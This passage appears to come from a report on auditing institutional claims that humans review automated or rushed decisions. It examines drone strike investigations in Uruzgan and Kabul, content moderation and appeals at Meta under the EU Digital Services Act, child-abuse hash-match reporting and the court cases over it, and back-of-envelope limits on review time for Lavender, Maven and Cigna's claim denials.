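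The controller spoke of identification as an obstacle to an attack rather than as an open question. People interviewed months later might not remember speaking that way, or might not admit it. According to the transcript, image analysts in Florida also reported a child near one of the vehicles, and members of the crew disputed it. Bryant described a similar exchange, in which someone raised the possibility of a child and a colleague dismissed it. But the transcript involves a different crew, so it shows only that such exchanges happened.

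The investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed people further up the chain of command. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes his finding that poorly functioning command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The commander had the authority to refuse the attack and had already used it to delay, but he lacked the information to use it well.

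### The Pentagon's casualty assessments

The failure at Uruzgan could have been exceptional. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) looked for patterns in a much larger set of files. The New York Times had used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The assessments cover strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

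Many of the credible cases involved confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Unlike automation bias, which starts with a machine's output, it can start with a tip or a hunch. In November 2016 a special operations team in Syria received a report of an explosives factory. The team saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It bombed a truck, saw what looked like secondary explosions and cited them to get approval for strikes on three buildings. The military's later review found no ammonium nitrate. The "explosions" were reflections from a nearby building, and the factory was probably a cotton gin.

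Other reviewers had too little to look at. Before some strikes, analysts spent as little as 11 seconds scanning the area for civilians. In Tabqa, Syria, the military bombed two suspected headquarters after collecting one minute of video of one and less than two minutes of the other.

The assessments had the same weaknesses. Investigators visited a strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. After a strike in Mosul on 6 January 2017, they watched 82 seconds of video, saw no dead or injured civilians and dismissed the allegation. Khan's reporting on the ground established that 16 civilians had died, which the Pentagon acknowledged in 2020.

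Khan visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and could pinpoint the impact and find survivors at 35. In its records, the military attributed 4 per cent of cases to misidentification, compared with 17 per cent at the sites the newspaper visited. The newspaper did not choose its sites at random, so 17 per cent is not an estimate for the whole air war. But one would expect reviewers to undercount misidentifications if they identify the dead from the same video that misled the people who fired.

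Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that investigators often cannot reach sites in hostile territory. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) had found that Central Command followed its targeting procedures but could improve its documentation of civilian casualties. This is compatible with Khan's findings, because a team can complete every required step and still mistake a cotton gin for a bomb factory.

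An anonymous imagery analyst told Khan that when superiors knew they had hit a bad target, they would order camera operators to "look somewhere else." The files confirm that video was often short or missing, but contain other explanations, such as faulty equipment. Without records of the orders given to camera operators, nobody can tell how often superiors hid a mistake.

The files also contain evidence of working oversight. Before a strike in Mosul in March 2017, operators twice cancelled a weapon's release because civilians had come into view. The third attempt killed a man pushing a cart, and the two cancellations are on record only because of his death. Casualty files begin with an allegation of harm, so they leave out the strikes that a careful reviewer prevented. This means they can show how review fails, but can't be used to work out how often it does.

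### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. By 29 August the US military had intelligence that the group responsible, ISIS-K, was planning another attack that might involve a white Toyota Corolla. According to a U.S. Central Command timeline (2021), a white Corolla arrived at a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K at 8:52 a.m. that day, and drones followed the car around the city for eight hours. At 4:53 p.m., after it had backed into a courtyard, a drone hit it with a missile.

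On 29 August, U.S. Central Command announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport. It said that secondary explosions indicated a "substantial amount of explosive material" in the car and that it had "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. Later that day, it acknowledged reports of civilian deaths and suggested that the explosions might have caused additional casualties. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the most senior U.S. military officer, called the strike "righteous".

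On 10 September, The New York Times published a reconstruction based on video and interviews with more than a dozen relatives and colleagues of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for a Californian aid group. He had spent the day collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and loading water canisters into his car. The reporters found no evidence of a bomb. Good Morning America's *US military investigating Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that on 13 September the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, still maintained that the strike had prevented an attack.

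On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and that the car had probably had no connection with ISIS-K. The fireball had most likely come from a propane tank. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but also said his forces had not had time to study the "pattern of life", meaning who normally came and went. Both statements can be true, because his forces could watch a car for eight hours and still not have enough time to learn who lived in a house.

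On 3 November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on a second investigation, for which he had interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it on one page. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls this "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the missile was fired. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the footage, while the team had hours.

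Said recommended a "red team", someone in the room whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he gives the example of a colleague objecting that suspicious behaviour "could also be very benign". Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but a red team is different because it is told to disagree. An auditor would still want to know whether its objections ever stop a strike.

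*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), published on 6 January 2023, is based on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation, which Khan obtained through a lawsuit she filed in September 2021. It shows how analysts fitted ordinary behaviour to their theory. They assessed that a package held explosives because of its "careful handling and size", and interpreted the car's "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance. One official thought a man who closed the gate behind the car was part of the plot.

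The pages also undermine the first official account. Within 20 minutes of the strike, several officials had learned that analysts saw possible civilian casualties on the video. Two to three hours after the strike, analysts assessed that three children had died, and an officer told the two top American commanders in Afghanistan. Central Command therefore had indications of civilian deaths on the first day. Khan's account doesn't establish whether the people who wrote the statement knew about them, so the evidence doesn't prove a deliberate lie.

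Central Command finished this investigation about a week and a half after the strike, which would be shortly before Kirby said the command was still working on its assessment. Senior officers may have been reviewing the completed report, but an auditor with access to Kirby's briefing notes would want to check what he had been told.

The investigation file is also incomplete. The operators of a CIA drone saw children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The released pages mention a surveillance drone outside military control but omit what its operators saw.

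### Which of the crews' claims held up

The table compares claims by people who worked on American strikes with records released later. It also includes what some of them reported during operations, because not everything operators say is criticism.

| Claim | Who made it | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | | |
| US strikes killed innocent civilians | The four airmen | Uruzgan, Kabul and many of the casualty files are examples, though none is tied to the four. |
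| Most people killed in Haymaker air strikes were not the intended targets | Hale, through the slides | The military's own totals show this. |
| **Left open** | | |
| A crew was told that a child it had seen was a dog | Bryant | He left before the period of the Haymaker slides and the casualty files, so neither covers the strike. |
| The military labelled unidentified dead as enemies by default | Hale | The slides use the label but do not contain the rule. |
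| The task force harmed far more civilians than it recorded | Hale | Khan found undercounting in Iraq and Syria, but nobody has published an independent count for these missions. |
| Superiors turned cameras away from mistakes | An imagery analyst | Footage was often missing, for reasons the files do not settle. |
| Leaders lied about the programme's effectiveness | The four airmen | Internal assessments of Haymaker were poor. The letter gives no public statement to compare with them. |
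| Civilian deaths helped militants recruit | The four airmen | Urban agreed that enemies use the deaths for recruitment, but none of the records measures the effect. |
| **Not borne out** | | |
| The Uruzgan convoy was an attacking force | The Predator crew on duty | The vehicles carried civilians. |
| The Kabul car was a threat and no civilians were nearby | The strike team | The car belonged to an aid worker's daily routine, and seven children died. |

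None of these records contradicts anything the former crew members said publicly. This only weakly supports their accounts, because many of their claims were too general to contradict. The claims that proved false came from people on duty who believed what they were saying. Their superiors relied on those claims when deciding to attack or when defending the strike afterwards.

### Matching the record to the claim

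An auditor needs a timestamped transcript or chat log, ideally alongside the video, to find out what reviewers noticed and when. The Uruzgan transcript recorded a warning and the response to it as they happened. Sworn statements are better for establishing why people drew a conclusion, as in Kabul, where the video could not have shown that analysts considered the car's route suspicious. But people give such statements after they know the outcome, and may make their reasoning sound more careful than it was.

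Neither kind of record can identify the dead. Identifying them in Kabul and Mosul took relatives, identity papers and visits to the site. Reporters without access to secret intelligence worked out who Ahmadi was a week before the Pentagon admitted its mistake, but his family could not have told them what the drone team had been thinking.

Official totals are useful only if readers know who qualifies as an enemy, whether a "casualty event" can include several victims, and which deaths count against a success rate.

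A finding that a strike was lawful does not show that the review was any good. Said found no violation of the law of war in Kabul, but he also found that confirmation bias had contributed to the deaths of ten civilians. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the Uruzgan strike to criticise the assumption that armed forces protect civilians adequately if they follow the law. An institution that responds to a complaint about hasty approvals by citing a legal review has not addressed the complaint.

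For Lavender, a log of when the officer called B. opened and approved each name could, unlike a total of the people killed, show at least roughly whether he spent 20 seconds on each one. Such records can be slow to appear. Outsiders in the United States waited 15 months for the Uruzgan file and 16 for part of the Kabul investigation, and they are still waiting for the investigation of the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

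## Content moderators and the recorded claim that a person looked

Companies that run social media and cloud storage must routinely put some claims about human review in writing, whereas outsiders had to wait for the drone files. In the European Union, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user whether it used automation. In the United States, the form on which companies report child sexual abuse material has a box for whether the company viewed the file. The value of each statement depends on how the people behind it work.

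### How a post reaches a moderator

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual moderation sequence. When a user uploads a post, software compares it with a database of material already known to break the rules and blocks any match. Other posts go online, typically within seconds. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, may then flag a post, or another user may report it.

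Whether a person then sees the post depends on thresholds that the company sets. Suppose a platform's classifier scores posts from 0 to 100 for violent threats. The platform might automatically delete posts that score above 95, send those between 60 and 95 to moderators, and leave the rest alone. Its claim that "trained moderators review flagged posts" could be true of the middle group while software alone made most of the deletions. If the company lowered the upper threshold to 80, the software would delete many more posts without review, and moderators would notice only a shorter queue.

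A moderator may also become involved only when the user appeals a deletion, and so can correct a mistake only after it has taken effect.

### Scores for speed and agreement

Employers commonly score moderators on pace and accuracy. According to Gizmodo, former YouTube moderators, some of whom sued the company, said they had to review 100 to 300 items a day with an expected error rate of 2 to 5 per cent.

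Counting moderators' errors requires a correct answer to compare against, and for most posts that answer is another person's opinion. In a small example from Tirnacop (2025), nine moderators reviewed 15 posts, with three moderators per post, and one analyst checked their work. The reported accuracy of 64.44 per cent is consistent with 29 of the 45 ratings matching the analyst's. If the analyst misread a post, a moderator who read it correctly would be marked wrong.

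This can favour moderators who confirm whatever the software proposes. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts for removal and six of the flags are wrong. An analyst who can see the flags rechecks all 100 posts and notices two of the six mistakes. One moderator confirms every flag. Another reads every post and catches five of the mistakes, including the two the analyst noticed.

| Moderator | Wrong decisions | "Errors" the analyst records | Within a 2 per cent limit? |
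|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Reads every post | 1 | 3 | No |

The careful moderator fails because three correct decisions differ from the analyst's. With a 5 per cent limit, both moderators would pass, which would remove the penalty for reading the posts but would not reward it.

Speed targets also give moderators a reason to confirm flags. Confirming a flag may take one click, while overruling it can mean watching a whole video, working out a piece of slang and looking up an exception in the rules. A moderator with 300 items to finish has to make up that time on other posts.

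Companies have good reason to measure agreement, since two users who post the same thing should get the same result. The distortion is also smaller if the analyst judges each post without seeing the flag or the moderator's answer. An auditor should ask what the analyst could see, and whether the company ever tests moderators on posts it already knows the correct answer to.

### What moderators have said

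Some recent testimony describes moderators ignoring or correcting AI suggestions rather than rubber-stamping them. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators for The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), and all but one said their AI tools made the job harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation contractor in Kazakhstan, said the AI's suggestions were off about 80 per cent of the time and "We don't even look at them." A moderator identified as Kevin estimated that the system failed him up to 70 per cent of the time, and said he took the time to correct it.

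If these accounts are right, Kadenova and Kevin exercise their own judgment. But the percentages are personal estimates, and a system can be right to flag a video even when it gives the wrong reason. Kevin's system once pointed to a low fuel gauge in a video of a car when it should have pointed to a speedometer reading 200 kilometres per hour. It also identified a young child as 17, a mistake that could change what happens to a post. An interviewer would want to know how often Kadenova's corrections stood and whether she ever rejected a correct suggestion.

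Companies describe their tools very differently. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and cut mistakes by over 60 per cent. Both this and Kevin's account can be true, because the two systems may have nothing in common. Meta also says that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If Meta treats their decisions as the correct answers, its accuracy figure also measures agreement with reviewers.

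Much of the best-known testimony from content moderators concerns working conditions and job losses rather than whether a person looked at the content. In Kenya, Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions. More than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 over their dismissal, and a doctor later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in over 140 of them. Meta replied that its contracts with such companies set expectations for counselling, training and pay. In Germany, Cengiz Haksöz, who moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Essen, told a parliamentary committee in June 2023 about the psychological strain of the work. TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to replace their team of about 150 with AI and contractors.

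Low pay and trauma are serious complaints, but a moderator's pay doesn't show how carefully they reviewed posts. Testimony about trauma does support one part of the official account, because people who have nightmares about particular videos must have watched them. It is weak evidence of whether they could refuse the software's recommendation or had time to think. To judge that, an auditor needs the parts of a witness's account that cover quotas, scoring, what was on the screen, the languages the moderator could read, and what happened after a disagreement. The Berlin dispute matters mainly for its date, because an account of how people reviewed German posts in early 2025 may not apply a year later, when other people or software may have been reviewing them.

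### The disputed bans at Meta

Since 2025, thousands of people have complained that Meta wrongly banned them from Facebook and Instagram, many for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to TechRound. The users' main accusation is that AI both imposes the bans and handles the appeals, according to an August 2025 BBC report quoted by Slashdot. None of the banned users in the BBC's examples had learned which post broke the rules.

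Meta replied that it enforces its policies with both AI and human oversight, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. The company admitted a problem with Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider one. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Meta at one point confirmed "excessive account bans" connected with a global push against child exploitation.

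Meta admitted that some of the bans were wrong. TechRound reports that after the BBC raised particular cases, a Meta spokesperson told the BBC that the company's teams had reviewed the accounts and found that Meta had removed them in error. People did look at the accounts then, but perhaps nobody had looked at the earlier appeals. A moderator may also have looked at them and made a mistake, or lacked information that the reporters later supplied.

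The speed and wording of a refusal are also weak evidence of whether a person reviewed the case. A user who wrote to AARP, an American organisation for older people, had received a permanent ban within minutes of appealing. Software can answer that fast, and so can a moderator with a short queue. In the *Public Comments Portal* of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, one person complains of getting the same message each time "without any human involvement", but moderators who answer from a template would also send identical messages. The board criticised Meta's account bans in June 2026 for a lack of due process, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026).

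By then Meta had made a more testable claim. Its statement on AI enforcement, updated on 19 March 2026, lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that people handle. But The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) says the company's March announcement gave AI more power to judge accounts and handle the appeals. Both descriptions can be true if software rejects most appeals and people decide only the few that go further, but then Meta's claim about final decisions would not apply to most users who appeal.

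The Next Web, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion in March 2026 over alleged fraud. Hanson runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. That decision seems to have been final, so by Meta's own description a person should have made it, unless it came before the arrangement took effect.

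Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that the new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. He added that older tools had imposed all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. His reply defends the tools' accuracy but gives no baseline for the 13 per cent, which could mean 87 wrongful bans instead of 100 or 87,000 instead of 100,000. It also leaves open whether anyone read Hanson's appeal. Meta could settle that by showing who decided the appeal, when, and what that person had opened.

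### Records under the Digital Services Act

Because the Hansons run their business from Portugal, they can invoke the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 entitles users to complain about removed posts and suspended accounts through the platform's own system. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise the decisions on those complaints and may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". This resembles the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but it applies specifically to appeals and does not require a person to make the original decision.

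The wording is open to dispute, since an employee who watches a dashboard while software rejects 10,000 complaints is arguably supervising. The ban on solely automated decisions suggests that a person has to contribute something to each decision, but the article does not specify what they must contribute or how long they must spend on it. A useful review also depends on the information the reviewer has. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users submit explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission was right, even an attentive moderator would have had to judge an appeal mostly on what the first decision-maker had seen.

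The Act also requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons for each restriction, disclosing any use of automation, and to send a copy to a public database that the Commission runs. Each entry records whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

An auditor can use these labels to check whether a person was involved at all. If a platform tells reporters that people decide every account suspension but labels thousands of suspensions "fully automated", its own records contradict that claim. The middle label, "partly automated", is much less informative because it could apply whether a moderator studied a flagged post for ten minutes or confirmed the flag in two seconds. The platform chooses the label, and the database records neither the review time nor the outcome of any appeal.

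Platforms must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. These figures can mislead if a platform counts as errors only the removals it reverses on appeal, because careful reviewers then make the software look less accurate. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and 200 of the affected users appeal. If reviewers reject appeals with little scrutiny and reverse only 20 removals, the reported error rate is 0.2 per cent. If they review the appeals carefully and reverse 180, it is 1.8 per cent. The true rate is 5 per cent in both cases.

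Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handled 4,600 cases from people who said that Meta had wrongly suspended them. Meta supplied evidence in fewer than 100 of these cases, or about 2 per cent, according to a BBC report summarised in Melnychenko's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal*. Meta may have had evidence in the other cases, but nobody outside the company could examine it.

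### The child-abuse report form

In the United States, online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. Companies do not have to search for this material, but many do. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files.

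Companies find much of the child sexual abuse material on their services by hash matching. A person at the company or at NCMEC looks at an image and classifies it as abuse. Software then converts the file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and adds it to a list. When another user uploads the same file, the software computes the same hash and finds it on the list. A match therefore relies on a person's earlier judgment of a copy of the file, whereas a classifier flags a new image without any such judgment.

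The company may report the match at once or have an employee open the file first. The form has a checkbox to record whether someone opened it, "File Viewed by Company", which Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* reproduces. The observatory found that platforms often do not indicate whether they viewed a file, so an empty box may mean that nobody looked or that the company did not fill in the form properly.

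The box matters in court because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search. It does not restrict private parties. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a damaged package and found white powder, and the Supreme Court held that federal agents could look inside without a warrant because they would learn nothing new. The police can make the same argument about a suspect's file if a Google employee has already opened it, but if only software has examined the file, they may be the first people to see what it shows.

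In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to view four email attachments that Google's software had matched but no employee had opened. The Second Circuit ruled the same way on a Google match in *United States v. Maher* (2024), although it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already decided that investigators could view a file without a warrant if the software had found an exact match.

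New rulings in 2026 deepened the split. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a Google reviewer had opened 31 of 156 files, and Google's report identified which ones. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant, which the Fourth Circuit held was an illegal search. The court still upheld the conviction because the evidence used against Lowers emerged months later through a chain of other events.

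In July, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The judges reasoned that hash matching merely saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded, and that a computer is less likely than a human to mismatch two images. They had uncontested testimony that files with the same hash are the same file, whereas the Fourth Circuit had found no evidence in its record on the accuracy of Google's algorithm or its reviewers.

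Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) left the question open. Google had sent 19 reports about Stephen Johnson's files and noted that no employee had viewed them. The software also flags modified or partial copies of known videos, so the judges could not tell whether anyone had seen exactly what Johnson had stored. They upheld Johnson's conviction because a magistrate judge had later told the detective that he needed no warrant, and the detective had relied on that advice.

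The law can even differ within one state. In 2025 a federal court in Wisconsin ruled that an agent had acted illegally by viewing files that the reports marked as unviewed, and it refused to excuse the search as a good-faith mistake, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). In January 2026 the state's supreme court ruled that police could view a 16-second Snapchat video that no one at the company had opened, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed his petition for the conference of 28 September.

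### What a ticked box proves

These courts ask whether someone looked, not how carefully, because they want to know what the police learned afterwards. The Eleventh Circuit observed that a private search need not be thorough, and that its scope depends more on which files someone examined than on how closely. A moderator who glances at an image for a second and misjudges the person's age has still viewed the file. A truthful tick therefore shows at most that a person was present and had access to the image, which is only part of what real review requires.

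A tick recording that a person viewed a file may also be untrue. William Lawshe, a Verizon customer in Florida, stored legal pornography on the company's cloud service, which the contractor Synchronoss ran. Software matched one of his images to a hash that NCMEC had tagged "unconfirmed", meaning that whoever examined the original could not establish that it showed abuse. The report to NCMEC stated that Synchronoss "had viewed the entire contents" of the image and that it showed a prepubescent child. The police arrested Lawshe, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

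Lawshe sued both companies, alleging that they sent such reports instantly, without human review, and that anyone who looked would have seen adults. In *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims about this image proceed in February 2025. At that stage she had to assume that his allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026 and the court then vacated the order, so no court found that the statement was false.

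Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, doubts that human review would have helped. She asks why the police arrested Lawshe if the people in the image were so obviously adults. The police may not have looked at it properly either, or the image may have been harder to judge than Lawshe says. Pfefferkorn also argues that requiring a person to open every match would overwhelm companies and expose more moderators to traumatic images. NCMEC's figures support her on the burden, since only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. A company that skips the viewing for this reason has a good defence if it leaves unticked the box saying that a person viewed the file.

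Software can automatically record that a person viewed a file. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, the manual for an open-source moderation tool called Coop, explains that a reviewer classifies each image or video in a case and clicks a button to submit the report. Coop then marks each file and its EXIF data, which includes details such as the date and camera model, as viewed by the company. The entry for the file has some basis, since the reviewer has to classify it. But the manual's description of the review screen includes no step for examining EXIF data, so that entry may not reflect anything a person did.

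Companies can also mean different things when they tick the same box, as Pfefferkorn points out about "Generative AI" in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Amazon's AI division submitted more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 that counted towards NCMEC's total for generative AI. Pfefferkorn recounts Bloomberg's finding that the reports came from scans of data for training AI models and that none of the material was AI-generated. An Amazon spokesperson conceded that the reports included a high percentage of false positives. The meaning of "Viewed" could also vary, from watching a full video to seeing a thumbnail.

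NCMEC does not verify what companies write on the form, according to Garrett Discovery, a forensics firm that works on criminal cases. In places that follow *Wilson*, a tick lets the police open the file without a warrant. If a company began ticking the box more often after 2021, its staff might have been opening more files, or it might only have changed the default setting. To find out, an auditor would have to ask who or what ticks the box, whether a reviewer can submit a report without opening the file, and what the company means by "viewed".

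Even so, a specific claim of human review is more useful than a general assurance that people remain in charge. Lawshe could challenge the sentence about his image because it named a specific company, file and act. Hanson has only a policy statement about who is supposed to decide appeals like hers.

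## Calculating how much time each review could have had

An outsider who knows how many cases an institution decided, and roughly how many people were available to review them, can calculate the most time each case could have received on average. This requires no log of individual reviews. The formula is:

maximum average review time = (reviewers on duty × hours × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ cases

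Suppose 40 of the invented insurer's nurses each work an eight-hour day, spend three quarters of it reviewing and together close 4,800 requests. They have 240 hours for reviewing, or three minutes per request. If a proper check takes at least ten minutes, at most 30 per cent of the requests can have had one, even if the nurses spent no time on the rest. The auditor gets that percentage by dividing the average time per request by the minimum time a proper check needs.

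"Reviewers on duty" means the number at work at any one moment, so a staff of 60 on three equal shifts counts as 20. Staff numbers sometimes appear in interviews with officials, court filings, job advertisements and the accounts of former employees. "Hours" is the length of the period in which the reviewers handled the cases. Institutions rarely publish the share of time that reviewers spend reviewing, but former staff can describe a typical day. Without such evidence, an auditor can set the share at 100 per cent, which favours the institution.

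The number of cases is usually the easiest figure to find, because institutions tend to publicize it. But announced totals often leave out the cases that reviewers rejected, which also took time. An auditor can estimate an upper limit on the time per review by assuming the highest plausible number of reviewers and the lowest plausible number of cases. If the claim of careful review fails on those assumptions, it will also fail on more realistic ones.

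### Lawyers and targets in Gaza

To try to reconcile the two accounts of Lavender, Elliott used the Israeli Air Force's own figures. It said it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign in October 2023 and 3,600 in the first 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran had said that 50 was a "close" estimate of the maximum number of military lawyers working in rotation on Gaza. Elliott assumed that some had not yet been mobilised, that others had different duties and that the rest worked 12-hour shifts. This left perhaps ten on duty at a time, which he called a generous estimate.

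At 36 targets an hour, ten lawyers could have spent nearly 17 minutes on each, though Elliott thought it implausible that so few could keep up a diligent review at that pace. The limit would be about 42 minutes if all 50 had been available in two equal shifts, and just over eight with five on duty. Mimran also said that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent proposed targets back, so the lawyers must have looked at more than the 3,600 that the air force struck.

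Seventeen minutes might be enough to confirm the legal basis for striking a rocket launch site that the army had watched for months, but it would probably be too little for a family home with an unknown number of people inside. The calculation therefore gives an auditor good reason to ask what the lawyers checked, though it does not prove rubber-stamping.

Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war. If it had validated half of them, and each of those needed only a five-minute update, the lawyers would have had about 28 minutes for each new target. But Elliott argues that even an old target needs a current estimate of how many civilians an attack would harm.

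Cox, the former military lawyer who disputed Elliott's use of anonymous sources, also objected to the premise that every target needs a lawyer. He called legal review of each file a best practice that armies cannot always follow in large-scale combat, and said that commanders and their staff learn to apply the law themselves. If lawyers saw only a third of the targets, they had up to 50 minutes for each. But Cox also said he had reviewed thousands of files and had several times raised concerns that prevented civilian deaths, so leaving lawyers out removes a check that, by his account, has saved lives. Elliott replied that legal review is central to Israel's own defence of its air campaign. An auditor should ask the army which targets its lawyers reviewed, because Cox's argument explains the pace only if they reviewed some of the targets rather than all of them.

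The same calculation can leave much less time per review at another stage. The Israeli military says an operational commander decides on each strike. If one commander had approved all 36 targets an hour, he or she would have had at most 100 seconds for each. Several commanders may have shared the work, so an auditor would need to know how many.

### The 37,000 names

Four officers said Lavender had marked 37,000 people, and one officer estimated that analysts spent 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, reviewing every name would have taken about 206 hours of work. A hundred analysts could have finished in just over two hours.

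This calculation is only an illustration, because the 37,000 was a peak and nobody has shown that staff reviewed every name. Estimating the time needed for longer checks is more useful. At ten minutes each, checking 37,000 names would take about 6,170 hours, or roughly eight days for 100 analysts working eight hours a day. At an hour each, it would take the same analysts 46 days. The army's targeting directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had other work, but they could have spent longer than 20 seconds on a name if the army had been willing to approve fewer targets or wait longer for them.

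The officer called B. also said he handled dozens of names a day. At the 20 seconds he said he spent on each, even 90 names would have taken only half an hour. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, the number of names does not explain why he spent so little time on each. The officers' explanation, that the army had told them to check only whether the target was male, fits these numbers better.

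### Maven's capacity in Iran

GZERO Media (2026) reports figures from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson on Maven, the US military's targeting software. Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. If ten reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would have about 14 minutes per target at the lower rate and about three at the higher rate.

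Ten is an assumed number, and both rates describe what the software could handle, which may be far more than people asked of it. For comparison, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

| Targets per day | What the number describes | Limit with 10 reviewers | Limit with 50 reviewers |
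|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | Average struck in Iran | 42 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | Maven's reported earlier capacity | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 | Maven's reported later capacity | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

Reviewers presumably looked at more targets than the military struck, so they would have reviewed more than 342 a day. The exact number depends on how many proposals they rejected or put aside for later.

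Much of the checking may also have happened before the war, because intelligence staff compile a database of possible targets in advance. The White House count includes some 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and staff could have studied factories years earlier. Such early work saves time only if someone confirms that it is still correct, which apparently did not happen before the strike on the Minab school. An auditor would therefore ask Central Command how many people were on duty at each stage and how many of the 13,000 targets were in the database before 28 February.

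Operators' testimony can reveal more about these reviews than the totals do. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little of why the machine had flagged each target, so more time would probably not have helped him much.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The calculation is far more damaging for Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, or two and a half weeks for one full-time doctor.

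The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed it with a team at Cigna more than a decade earlier. They listed tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. When a bill arrives, software compares the code for the procedure with the code for the diagnosis. Cigna pays if the two match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide on claims, and that doctor signs the refusal.

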